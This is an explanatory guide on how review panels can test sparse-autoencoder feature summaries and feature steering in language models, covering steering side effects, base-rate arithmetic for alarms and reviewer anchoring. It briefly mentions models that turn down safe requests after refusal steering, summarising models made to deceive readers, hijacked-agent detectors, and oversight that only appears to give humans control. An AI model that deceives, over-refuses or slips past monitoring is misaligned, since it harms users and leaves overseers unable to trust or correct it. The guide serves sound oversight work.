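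Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried this combination on Qwen. Their unrelated tasks were a recipe for tomato soup, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre. The model could still do them with any one feature turned down by 500, but not with all three turned down by that amount. The recipe then kept its headings but filled them with invented codes, as in "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+", and the engine explanation kept repeating "high-pressure". A strict automatic search found placeholder codes in 7 of 72 replies, including 4 of the 12 soup recipes.

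The researchers' explanation is that each feature helps supply the content of a reply, and that the model can make up for losing one by relying more on the others. None of the three summaries suggests that the feature is useful for soup.

A simpler explanation is that three changes push the model further than one, and the researchers tested this in several ways:

- They replaced the three features with random directions that disturbed the activations by a similar amount. Only 6 of 2,400 replies contained placeholder codes.
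- They tried five other sets of three features, each giving a push of the same size. None of the 360 replies contained the codes, but an ordinary check for broken text flagged 8–54% of them, compared with 4% for the original set.
- On Llama, they turned one feature down far enough to match the combined push of three. It did about as much damage as the set.

A group of features can do damage that a single feature doesn't do at the same setting, and this held on all three models. It is less clear how much of the damage comes from the particular combination and how much from the size of the push. The product manager doesn't need to settle this, because either way the separate tests provide little information about the version customers will use.

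When the researchers turned three features up by 200 in Gemma, the model titled the soup recipe "Simple and Delicious Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup". The ordinary check flagged 58.3% of replies to the unrelated tasks, compared with none when the researchers turned up only one of the three features.

### Checks that miss repetition

An engineer may give reviewers a reassuring figure, such as "0% of replies broke down", alongside a feature control. The check that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe as standard flags a reply that has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row or contains 21 identical characters in a row. It catches "hair hair hair hair hair hair" but not a reply that keeps repeating a whole sentence.

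A better check divides the number of different words by the total number of words. One of Qwen's steered answers contained the sentence "I ponder on the nature of self-examination and its implications", which has ten different words. If a model wrote it six times, the reply would have 60 words but only ten different ones, and the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.17. The standard check would pass this reply because no word appears twice in a row.

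When the researchers turned up the three Qwen features by 500, the standard check flagged none of the replies to the unrelated tasks, even though word variety had fallen to 35% of its normal level and every reply had lost variety or repeated phrases.

Another common measure is how well the unsteered model predicts the text. This fails too, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and score well, while a real change of voice scores badly.

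Anyone who reads a few of these replies will notice the repetition, but a reviewer who has seen "0%" may not read them.

### What the list leaves out

A dashboard has room for perhaps ten features, and its designers will naturally choose ones with clear names. This makes the model look better understood than it is. Karne's version of Gemma has 62 layers with 16,384 features each, or just over a million. Neuronpedia supplied summaries for four of those layers, about 6% of the features, before anyone picked the ten for the screen.

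If "flattery" isn't on the list, a reviewer may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't flatter. The feature may be in a layer without summaries, or have a name such as "compliments" that the reviewer doesn't connect with flattery. It may also have failed to fire because of the language or wording of the conversation.

The dictionary may be missing some of what the model computes, in which case even a full list of its features would omit it. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq pointed out that when researchers replaced a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model usually got worse at predicting text, to about the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. The comparison with computing power is only approximate, and newer autoencoders may lose less.

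Some invented numbers show how little an absence can tell a reviewer. Suppose they start with a 20% suspicion that the model flatters users. If it does, a flattery feature has a 30% chance of appearing on the screen, and if it doesn't, there is a 5% chance of a false alarm. The probability that the model flatters, given that no such feature appears, is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.14 / 0.90 ≈ 16%.

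The empty screen should reduce the reviewer's suspicion from 20% to 16%, but many people would take it as an all-clear.

In a long list of features, some will seem meaningful by accident. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they tested.

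Méloux and colleagues cite findings that sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations of a randomly initialised network, which hasn't yet learned anything. If one feature in a thousand looked like "deception" by chance, a dictionary of 16,384 features would contain about 16 of them. A reviewer shown only the most convincing one would have good reason to be alarmed, but couldn't tell how many others someone had looked through to find it.

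All these errors can occur when everyone involved is honest, but models that write summaries can also be made to deceive their readers.

### The case that neurons are readable after all

Researchers turned to autoencoders because they thought neurons were too tangled to interpret. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image-recognition model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, used to share this view. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence.

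*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a new account in which the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape shared by cats and cars. In another famous example, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, and thought the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example.

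Cammarata blames the image model's messiness on its design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret at first, but 99–100% were after ordinary design improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged.

Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. In the audit, about 90% of these halves have one main function, 7% have two related functions and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, the OpenAI project had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

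On this view, many neurons that look muddled began with one job and gained related ones. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Two studies from November 2026 support part of the argument. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write neuron descriptions for another Qwen model. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage made a neuron fire or was random text. Random text is an easy comparison, as the "stop" example in the previous section shows. More impressively, the descriptions also helped to produce passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. Shone and Dunlap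 (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

The essay also has prominent critics. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the 2023 tests of neuron explanations, considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. The November measurements partly address Potts's objection but not Hilton's, because a person can understand many separate parts without understanding what they do together.

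*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Readers therefore have more neurons to interpret per token in larger models, even if every neuron has a clear function.

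### What readable neurons would and would not repair

If Cammarata is right, reviewers would benefit mainly because researchers could describe the model's own parts instead of an autoencoder's approximation of them. Nothing would be lost in reconstruction, and fewer summaries would have to cover unrelated things. Tigges and colleagues also trace which parts of the model drive a neuron and which use its output, so readers could learn more about the neuron's effects from their descriptions. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

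A neuron with a clear function can still have a misleading summary. Shone and Dunlap describe one in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the output, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description covers when the neuron activates and doesn't mention John. A reviewer could read that description carefully and still not know what switching the neuron off would do.

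Readable neurons would not solve the language problem by themselves. A neuron that detects only complaints could still miss more of those written in Cyrillic than in other scripts. Turning down several neurons together could also do damage that testing each one separately didn't reveal. A designer would still have to choose a few neurons to show on the screen.

The features in the Serbian and steering-grid studies come from a different part of the model, the residual stream, which is the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack concepts together in this stream even if they don't do so in neurons. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons while summaries of residual-stream features remained as unreliable as before.

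*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) offers some direct evidence for a company choosing a detector for harmful conversations. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by both what made them fire and what they added to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

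## Checking a feature summary before acting on it

A company can act on a feature summary either by using the feature as an alarm that picks out conversations for people to read, or by turning the feature up or down to change the model's replies. Before it does either, a mixed team can check the summary in six steps, most of which need no training in machine learning.

| Step | Who can do it |
|---|---|
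| 1. Read the example passages with the summary hidden | Any reviewer |
| 2. Write down what the feature should and should not fire on | Any reviewer, with a domain expert for the difficult cases |
| 3. Test those cases, including paraphrases and other languages | Reviewers write them, and an engineer runs them |
| 4. Compare the feature with similar ones | An engineer finds them, and reviewers read the passages |
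| 5. Vary the feature's strength, with a random control | A specialist in model internals, with reviewers judging the replies |
| 6. Confirm the result on ordinary conversations | An engineer draws the sample, and domain experts judge it |

Researchers have used each of these methods separately, but nobody has tested the whole sequence with a company's review panel.

### What three specialists did with 16,384 features

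The closest thing to a trial is the study of DECODE, which Kim and colleagues described in November 2026. DECODE is a tool for finding faulty features and summaries. Three researchers with one to three years' experience of studying model internals used it on 16,384 features from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each feature they could see 20 passages, summaries by three language models, and three scores for each summary. Two were the detection and fuzzing scores described earlier, and the third compared the general meaning of the summary with that of the passages. The tool also grouped the phrases on which the three summaries agreed.

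DECODE asks its questions in stages so that people have only one thing to decide at a time:

1. Do two similar features divide one concept in an arbitrary way?
2. If not, do the summaries match the passages?
3. If they don't match, what went wrong?

The answers put every feature into one of five categories.

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept without a sensible boundary |
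| Well explained | The summaries capture what the passages share |
| Missed syntax | The summaries omit a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word |
| Missed context | The summaries omit a shared topic, field or tone |
| Noisy activation | The passages have nothing coherent in common |

These categories are useful because they call for different remedies. A better prompt for the summarising model may fix a summary that missed syntax or context, but no rewording will help if the feature has no pattern.

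In about two hours, each specialist labelled between 138 and 168 items by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the remaining features. In all three sessions, roughly half of the features were labelled well explained and about 45% noisy. These totals are rough because the classifier imitated the specialists badly. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set of 233 features that one of them had labelled more slowly, with a language model's help. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the five categories equal weight, the specialists' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set is also one person's reading, so even the higher scores show only how closely the specialists agreed with that person.

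The study still gives a good reason to have people read passages. A rule that used only numerical thresholds identified 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classified 58% of them as well-explained. The specialists identified 67–87% of the noisy features in their sessions.

The specialists made little use of the scores. One ignored them, and another said they had hardly affected any decision. The third used them to confirm that a summary was good, but never changed a judgement. When a score was worse than guessing, this specialist reread the passages but found no new pattern.

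### Reading the passages before the summary

The specialist who consulted the scores also read the machine's summaries before the passages. For one feature, the summaries all gave the meaning as "missing". The specialist found few matches in the passages and marked the summaries as inadequate, but later looked more closely, noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same happened with two more features. Kim and colleagues did not see this effect with the other two specialists, who formed their own idea from the passages first.

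Here, reading the summary first led the specialist to search too narrowly and reject good descriptions, rather than to accept the summary too easily. Three features and one person are thin evidence, but larger studies of other tasks also found that AI output influenced people's judgement. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people judge products from customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews. The summary influenced people more when they read it before the reviews, whereas the reviews had about the same influence in either order. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more. In a pathology experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people who saw an AI's estimate moved about halfway towards it on average, and they shifted whether or not this improved their assessment.

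Kim and colleagues say that DECODE's use by less experienced people remains untested. If a summary can anchor someone who studies these features for a living, it can probably anchor a nurse or a support manager too. The safest design hides the summary until the reviewer has typed their own description. A reviewer who finds no pattern should write that down, because it may be the correct answer.

It also seems sensible to hide the scores at this stage. The specialists knew what the scores measured and could disregard them, but a lay reviewer who sees "85%" may take it as a measure of how true the summary is. Lay reviewers could also leave DECODE's last question to a specialist, since all three experts found it the hardest. One of them added that surface patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. Domain experts are likely to miss surface patterns because they read for meaning,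 so the software should outline any string of letters that recurs in the passages.

There is some direct evidence that domain experts can use a good summary. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, studied a system that searches medical documents. They gave five medical experts the summaries of 30 features, each with a passage, and asked whether the feature would fire. The averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30, and all three errors were missed firings. However, the researchers drew the features from the 60 with the best scores, so the result doesn't show whether experts can recognise bad summaries.

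### Writing predictions and testing them

Suppose a health company finds a feature summarised as "unsafe medication advice". The passages seem to fit the summary, and a pharmacist on the panel then writes down what other text should and shouldn't activate the feature.

| Test sentence | Should it fire? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| You can safely double your blood-pressure tablets if you feel unwell. | Yes | The plain case |
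| Feeling rough? Two of the heart pills instead of one won't hurt. | Yes | A paraphrase |
| Si se siente mal, puede duplicar sin peligro sus pastillas para la tensión. | Yes | Another language |
| Never double your blood-pressure tablets, even if you feel unwell. | No | The same words with the opposite advice |
| Take one blood-pressure tablet a day, as prescribed. | No | The same subject, handled safely |
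| You can safely double the garlic if you like it strong. | No | The same phrasing on another subject |

If the feature fires on "Never double", it probably responds to mentions of changing a dose, and an alarm built on it would flag the model's most careful replies.

The sentences that should not activate the feature matter as much as those that should, because they show when a summary is too broad, as in the earlier "stop" example. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with an imaginary "pets" neuron that responds to pictures of dogs and cats. Someone who sees only those pictures can't tell whether "pet" or "animal" is the better description.

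A plausible summary can fail completely when tested. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined a Gemma feature that Neuronpedia described as coding syntax related to web development or programming instructions. The feature's strength was zero on a sentence about putting a button in a web page, but 135.54 on a sentence about the programming language Dart, well above the highest strength Neuronpedia had on record. GPT-5 summarised a Llama feature as present-tense verbs ending in "-s". That feature stayed at zero on a sentence about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report, but fired on invented film titles such as "She Hates Paris". He, Zhao and colleagues chose these cases to show the advantages of their own method, so the cases don't indicate how often summaries fail. But anyone who can write an English sentence could have run the same tests.

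A summary can also be too narrow. In the medical search system, a feature named "pandemic impact" was active on a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life. The feature presumably responds to the effects of illness in general. A doctor would notice the mismatch at once, but only if someone tested the feature on a question unrelated to pandemics.

Before running the sentences, the team has to decide how to score a whole sentence and what strength counts as firing. If it decides afterwards, it can make almost any summary look right. The software agent built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando writes 24 cases by default, split between cases that should make the feature fire, cases that shouldn't, borderline cases and deliberately difficult ones. A panel could write that many in about an hour. The team should report the results for each type of case separately.

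Each language also needs separate results because of the gaps in the Serbian study. A fluent speaker should write or check the translations, since an expression that no Spanish patient would use tests the translation more than the feature.

Someone who hasn't seen the first set should then write a second one. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for features that matched a given concept and tested candidates on texts they had written themselves. Features that looked promising on those texts often did worse on a shared set the agents hadn't written. People who revise a summary after each failed test can run into the same problem.

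DECODE shows only a fixed set of passages. One of its specialists asked for a box where they could type new text and see whether the feature fired. This would be easy to add to any dashboard and would let reviewers test their predictions without waiting for an engineer.

### Comparing similar features

People will miss some faults if they test only one feature at a time, however carefully. One of the DECODE specialists looked at a feature that fired on "station", "static" and "Stanford", and at a similar one that fired on "state". Each summary seemed right when read with its own passages. After reading the two sets together, the specialist saw that the first feature covered words beginning with "sta" except "state". No difference in meaning explains that exception, so the specialist labelled the pair as incoherent splitting.

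An arbitrary exception in what a feature detects could make an alarm based on it unreliable. Suppose a bank's "disputed charge" feature fires on all messages disputing a charge except those containing the word "refund", which activate another feature instead. The bank's reviewers would see accurate flags and have no sign that a large group of complaints was missing.

The specialists found few such splits, affecting between 18 and 57 of the 16,384 features. The real number may be higher, because in their sessions they identified only 23–44% of the splits in the reference set. The threshold rule found 77%, so it makes sense for software to propose the pairs and for people to judge them. An engineer can find candidates by looking for pairs of features whose directions are close together. Reading the passages side by side requires no mathematics, though only specialists have tried it.

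Even an accurate summary often fits more than one feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in two small models. Of these, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". Some of the researchers' notes recorded differences that the label omitted, such as a feature firing mainly in algebra or in scientific writing. Features with the same label can also be in different layers, which makes them separate features. A request to turn down "the plural nouns feature" could refer to any of 101 features, so a panel should record the feature's number and layer along with its name.

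McCann proposes a test for this but hasn't yet run it. The tester takes two similar features, A and B, and collects texts on which only one of them fires. A reader sees A's summary with one text from each group and picks the text that makes A fire. The reader will usually be right if the summary distinguishes the features, and right about half the time if it fits both equally well. For the features above, the texts might contain "station" and "state". The summary "words beginning with 'sta'" fits both, so the reader would have to guess. Colleagues from any department could take this test, and it would give the panel a number they could understand.

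### Varying the strength, with a random control

If the company wants to turn the feature down, it needs a specialist to test the change, because the passages show only when the feature fires. As the steering-grid study showed, the specialist has to try several strengths in both directions and test in combination any features the company plans to change together. If the company only wants an alarm, it can skip this test.

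The specialist also needs to push the model by the same amount in random directions. Almost any strong push changes what a model writes, so a change in the replies isn't enough to show that this feature caused it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes such a comparison at three depths in a model. Between 15% and 31% of the random directions had a clearly consistent effect, against 74–79% of the selected features. This is good evidence that real features differ from random directions, but one impressive demonstration proves little, because some random directions have consistent effects too. The specialist should use several random directions and report all the results.

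A random push can also do harm. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that pushing in random directions reduced the variety of words by about a third, so the team should ask how the replies differ as well as whether they got worse.

Reviewers can judge whether changing a feature has the expected effect without knowing anything about activations. Suppose a company wants its assistant to be more cautious about medicines. A specialist generates three replies to each of 12 questions, one with the feature changed, one with a random change to the activations and one with no change. The specialist shuffles each set, and a pharmacist picks the most cautious reply. A pharmacist who was guessing would pick the reply with the changed feature about four times, and would have only about a 2% chance of picking it eight or more times. The pharmacist should also mark replies that are wrong or useless, because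 a model that refuses every question will look very cautious.

Random controls can also help with the earlier steps. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which concerns predictions about clinical trials, used one language model to name features and a second to identify, from each name, the passages on which the feature was active. On one task, 46% of the features passed, but so did 20% of random directions. A harder version separated them better, as 25% of features and 4% of random directions passed. A panel told only that a summary "passed" should ask how many random directions passed the same test.

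### Confirming on ordinary conversations

Test sentences contain dangerous advice far more often than real conversations do, which can make a poor alarm look excellent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature used as an alarm catches 90% of chats that contain harmful medical advice and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The company first tries it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless chats, then on 10,000 ordinary chats, of which 100 are harmful.

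| | Balanced test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chats | 100 | 100 |
| Other chats | 100 | 9,900 |
| Harmful chats flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Other chats flagged | 5 | 495 |
| Flags that are right | 90 of 95 (95%) | 90 of 585 (15%) |

The alarm behaves identically in both columns. It raises so many false flags in ordinary use because there are 99 harmless chats for every harmful one. If *p* is the share of chats that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the alarm catches and *f* the share of other chats that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

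*cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Overall accuracy would also hide the problem. The alarm classifies about 95% of the 10,000 chats correctly, but an alarm that never went off would classify about 99% correctly.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what the company does with flagged chats. If clinicians read all 585, which takes about 29 hours at three minutes each, they will find 90 harmful ones. A random sample of 585 would contain about six. But if the software blocks every flagged reply, it will withhold 495 harmless answers to stop 90 harmful ones. The alarm also misses ten harmful chats, which are among the 9,415 it didn't flag.

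Real detectors have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models on checking citations. If 2% of citations were faulty, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that ranked attacks above harmless activity 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the detector was set to catch about 80% of them, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

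The share of alerts that are right depends on the kind of harmless cases as well as their number. At the same 2%, 11.7% of that detector's alerts were right when the harmless cases were all ordinary, but only 3.9% were right when they all resembled attacks. For a medical assistant, the difficult harmless cases include warnings against an overdose and replies to pharmacists who ask about maximum doses. Clinicians can say which of these are common in their service. The engineer should then measure the false-flag rate on a random sample of real conversations, using the formula for how much a panel has to read to set the sample size.

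Companies rarely know exactly how common a harm is. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting the share of flags that would be correct across a range of plausible harm rates. For the invented alarm, 1.8% of flags would be correct if one chat in 1,000 is harmful, and 49% if one in 20 is.

The same paper suggests running checks only at points where a mistake would be costly. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 chats mention a medicine, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. If the alarm ran only on those 2,000 chats, it would flag 81 harmful chats and about 96 harmless ones, so 46% of its flags would be right. The real share would probably be lower, because this calculation assumes the alarm still wrongly flags only 5% of harmless chats, and harmless talk about medicines is what the alarm is most likely to mistake for harmful advice.

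If the company plans to change the feature's strength instead, the last test is to generate replies to a random sample of real questions with and without the change. Domain experts then compare the replies without knowing which is which. Some of the questions will have nothing to do with medicines, and the replies to those may show that the change has made the model worse on other topics.

### What the panel may record after each step

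People who read that a feature fires on dangerous advice can easily conclude that it makes the model give dangerous advice. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates such claims into three levels, and evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. Observation can show that two things occur together. An intervention can show that changing one changes the other, under the conditions tested. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different.

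The table applies this to the invented medication feature.

| After this step | The panel may record | It may not yet record |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the passages | "Fires on these examples, most of which concern doses" | "Detects unsafe advice" |
| Writing predictions | "We expect it to fire on these cases and not on those" | Any result |
| Testing the cases | "Fired on 9 of 10 unsafe sentences and 2 of 14 safe ones, in English and Spanish" | "Works in any language" |
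| Comparing similar features | "Misses advice about insulin, which another feature covers" | "Is the model's only feature for unsafe advice" |
| Varying the strength | "At this setting, makes replies to our 12 questions more cautious than random pushes do" | "Makes the assistant safer" |
| Trying the alarm on ordinary chats | "In June's sample, 15% of flags were right" | "Unflagged chats are safe" |
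| Trying the change on ordinary chats | "Changes this behaviour in use, in this version of the model" | "Will do the same after the next update" |

After an incident, a panel may want to write that the feature caused a particular reply. Joshi and colleagues consider such counterfactual claims largely impossible to verify without carefully controlled data. The panel can instead record that the feature was active at the time, and in how many repeated runs turning it down changed the reply.

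### Signs that a check has become a formality

A company that checks hundreds of summaries will be tempted to hurry. Even with software built for the job, the DECODE specialists averaged between 28 and 65 seconds per item, depending on the person and the stage. A panel that approves 40 summaries in a 15-minute meeting spends about 22 seconds on each, which is barely enough time to read the passages.

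Another sign is that nobody ever disagrees with the machine. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it, whatever the official process is. If a quarter of the summaries were wrong, reviewers who caught every error would approve 20 in a row only about 0.3% of the time. The same paper recommends tracking how often reviewers record a judgement before seeing the machine's, and how often they catch planted faults. To plant a fault here, the organiser could attach one feature's summary to another feature's passages.

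Reviewers are unlikely to catch all the planted faults. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so a company that plants only absurd summaries will overestimate how well its reviewers catch subtler faults. The experts also didn't always act on the errors they recognised. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI's rating was wrong, and 17% where it was right.

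The records can show that people have stopped checking. Reviewers' descriptions may start to repeat the wording of the summary they weren't supposed to have seen, every test sentence may turn out as predicted, or entries may move from "fires on these examples" to "changes this behaviour in use" with no test results in between. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to give humans control but don't, and suggests examining whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. For feature summaries, the company can count how many times in the past year a failed check led it to rename a feature, remove it from the dashboard or abandon a planned change.

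## Choosing how to change the behaviour: instructions, training or feature controls

A panel may do better to rewrite an instruction than to adjust a feature, even when the feature has passed every check. In the earlier example, a billing assistant agrees with customers who have the refund rules wrong. The panel wants it to correct them politely and still agree with customers who are right. The company could add a rule to the assistant's instructions, train the model further, or turn down a feature summarised as "agreeing with the user".

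Not every company has all three options. A company that rents a developer's model over the internet can write instructions and sometimes pay for further training, but it usually can't access the model's activations. For steering, a company needs a model it runs itself or a supplier that offers the control.

### What a reviewer can specify, foresee, test and undo

| | Instructions | Further training | Steering |
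|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | The rule in their own words, with its exceptions | Example replies, and judgements of the model's replies | A feature from the available list, and a strength |
| Foresee | A good deal, though the model may misapply a clear exception | Little, because the model may generalise from the examples in unexpected ways | Little, because the summary describes when the feature fires |
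| Test | The same day, on saved scenarios | After a training run, by comparing the old and new models | One setting in minutes, but a proper test needs several strengths and random controls |
| Undo | Delete the sentence | Restore the earlier model, losing whatever else the run taught it | Return the slider to neutral |

The refund rule depends on whether the customer is right. A written instruction can include that condition, but a simple slider can't, because it reduces agreement with customers whether they are right or wrong.

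Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, a sales pitch from November 2024, suggests getting round this by steering the model only in certain situations. Its example is a customer-service agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects that the customer is angry. Any support manager could point out that customers would soon learn to act angry to get the discount. The company would also need a reliable way to detect anger, so it would have two features to check instead of one.

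In training, reviewers specify the change through examples, and the model may pick up something they didn't intend. If all the example replies that correct a customer are also short, the model may learn to be curt.

In *FairSteer*, a paper on reducing bias, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) object that fixes made through instructions in the prompt are unstable because they depend on exact wording, and that further training is expensive and can make a model lose abilities it had before. They were proposing a steering method, so they had a reason to stress the faults of the alternatives, but a panel can easily check the objection about wording by writing its rule in three different ways and comparing the replies.

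### What a feature slider does to the activations

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the arithmetic of one common design, which holds a feature at whatever strength the user chooses. Because the autoencoder's decoder is a simple sum, their equations reduce to

*x*′ = *x* + (*α* − *z*)*d*

Here *x* is the activation, *z* is the feature's current strength, *α* is the strength set on the slider and *d* is the feature's direction. In an invented example, the activation is (2, 1, 3), and the "agreeing" feature has strength 4 and direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Setting the slider to 0 subtracts four times the direction and leaves (−0.4, 1, −0.2).

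Politeness might also have a direction, say (0.8, 0.6, 0). The MIT team's formula for scoring prompts gives the activation a politeness score of 2.2 before the change and 0.28 after it. The reviewer changed only the agreement setting, but this also removed most of the politeness because the two directions partly overlap.

Some overlap between features is unavoidable, because a list of 4,096 numbers allows only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and dictionaries contain many more features than that. The change also spreads, because every later layer computes its numbers from the altered ones.

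This kind of slider acts on every token, including those in the user's question. When Jørgensen and Hansen increased the strength of a "China" feature in Google's Gemma 2 and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended the Forbidden City in "China's capital". Montgomery is a state capital, so the steering may have changed the country but kept the idea of a capital.

Some sliders instead add a fixed amount to the feature's current strength, which can introduce its effect into text where the feature was inactive. Others multiply the strength, so they do nothing unless the feature is already active. All three types can look identical on a screen, but "+50%" would mean something different on each, so reviewers should ask what the slider does when the feature is inactive.

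### Anthropic's test of 29 features

In 2024 Anthropic showed that turning up one feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet made the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) describes a more systematic test. The model is now long out of date, but few studies have measured so many side effects at once.

The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and politics and steered each one at strengths from −20 to 20. They gave the steered model two tests of knowledge, a standard test of social bias, and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. Between −5 and 5, steering did little harm to the model's knowledge. Further out, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. The safe range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. (The units belong to that study, so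 a 5 on another company's slider may be far too strong.)

Within the safe range, some features did what their names suggested. Moving "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from −5 to 5 increased the model's anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%.

Turning the "Gender bias awareness" feature up from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The label would mislead almost anyone, including a policy officer who turned the feature up to make the model fairer. Anthropic suggests the model may have started to overemphasise gender. It also points out that its automated summaries recorded the topics on which a feature fired, which don't necessarily show whether the feature increases or reduces bias.

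Setting the "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature to 5 did reduce the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. A reviewer couldn't have known from the names that this feature would help and "Gender bias awareness" would not.

In Anthropic's preliminary comparison, prompting had a similar mix of intended and unintended effects on the political questions, so a panel that changes an instruction also has to test other subjects. All these results come from multiple-choice tests, which may miss changes that a person reading whole conversations would notice.

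*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports side effects from steering the small model Phi-3 Mini towards refusal. The model turned down more safe requests, and its scores for factual recall and reasoning fell even though it never refused a question in those tests. A reviewer who checked only for unnecessary refusals would have missed the drop in scores.

### Whether steering works as well as asking

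*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with the ordinary alternatives on 500 concepts taken from Neuronpedia's feature summaries. The task was to make one of two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in its answers to unrelated requests. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

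3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0. The answer about Beijing, from the later paper by Jørgensen and Hansen, got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency, but 0 overall because it ignored the request.

The benchmark also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

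| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Full further training (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its summary | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

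Using labelled examples instead of the feature's summary to choose it improved detection a lot but did not improve steering. This fits the finding by Arad and colleagues that few features are good at both.

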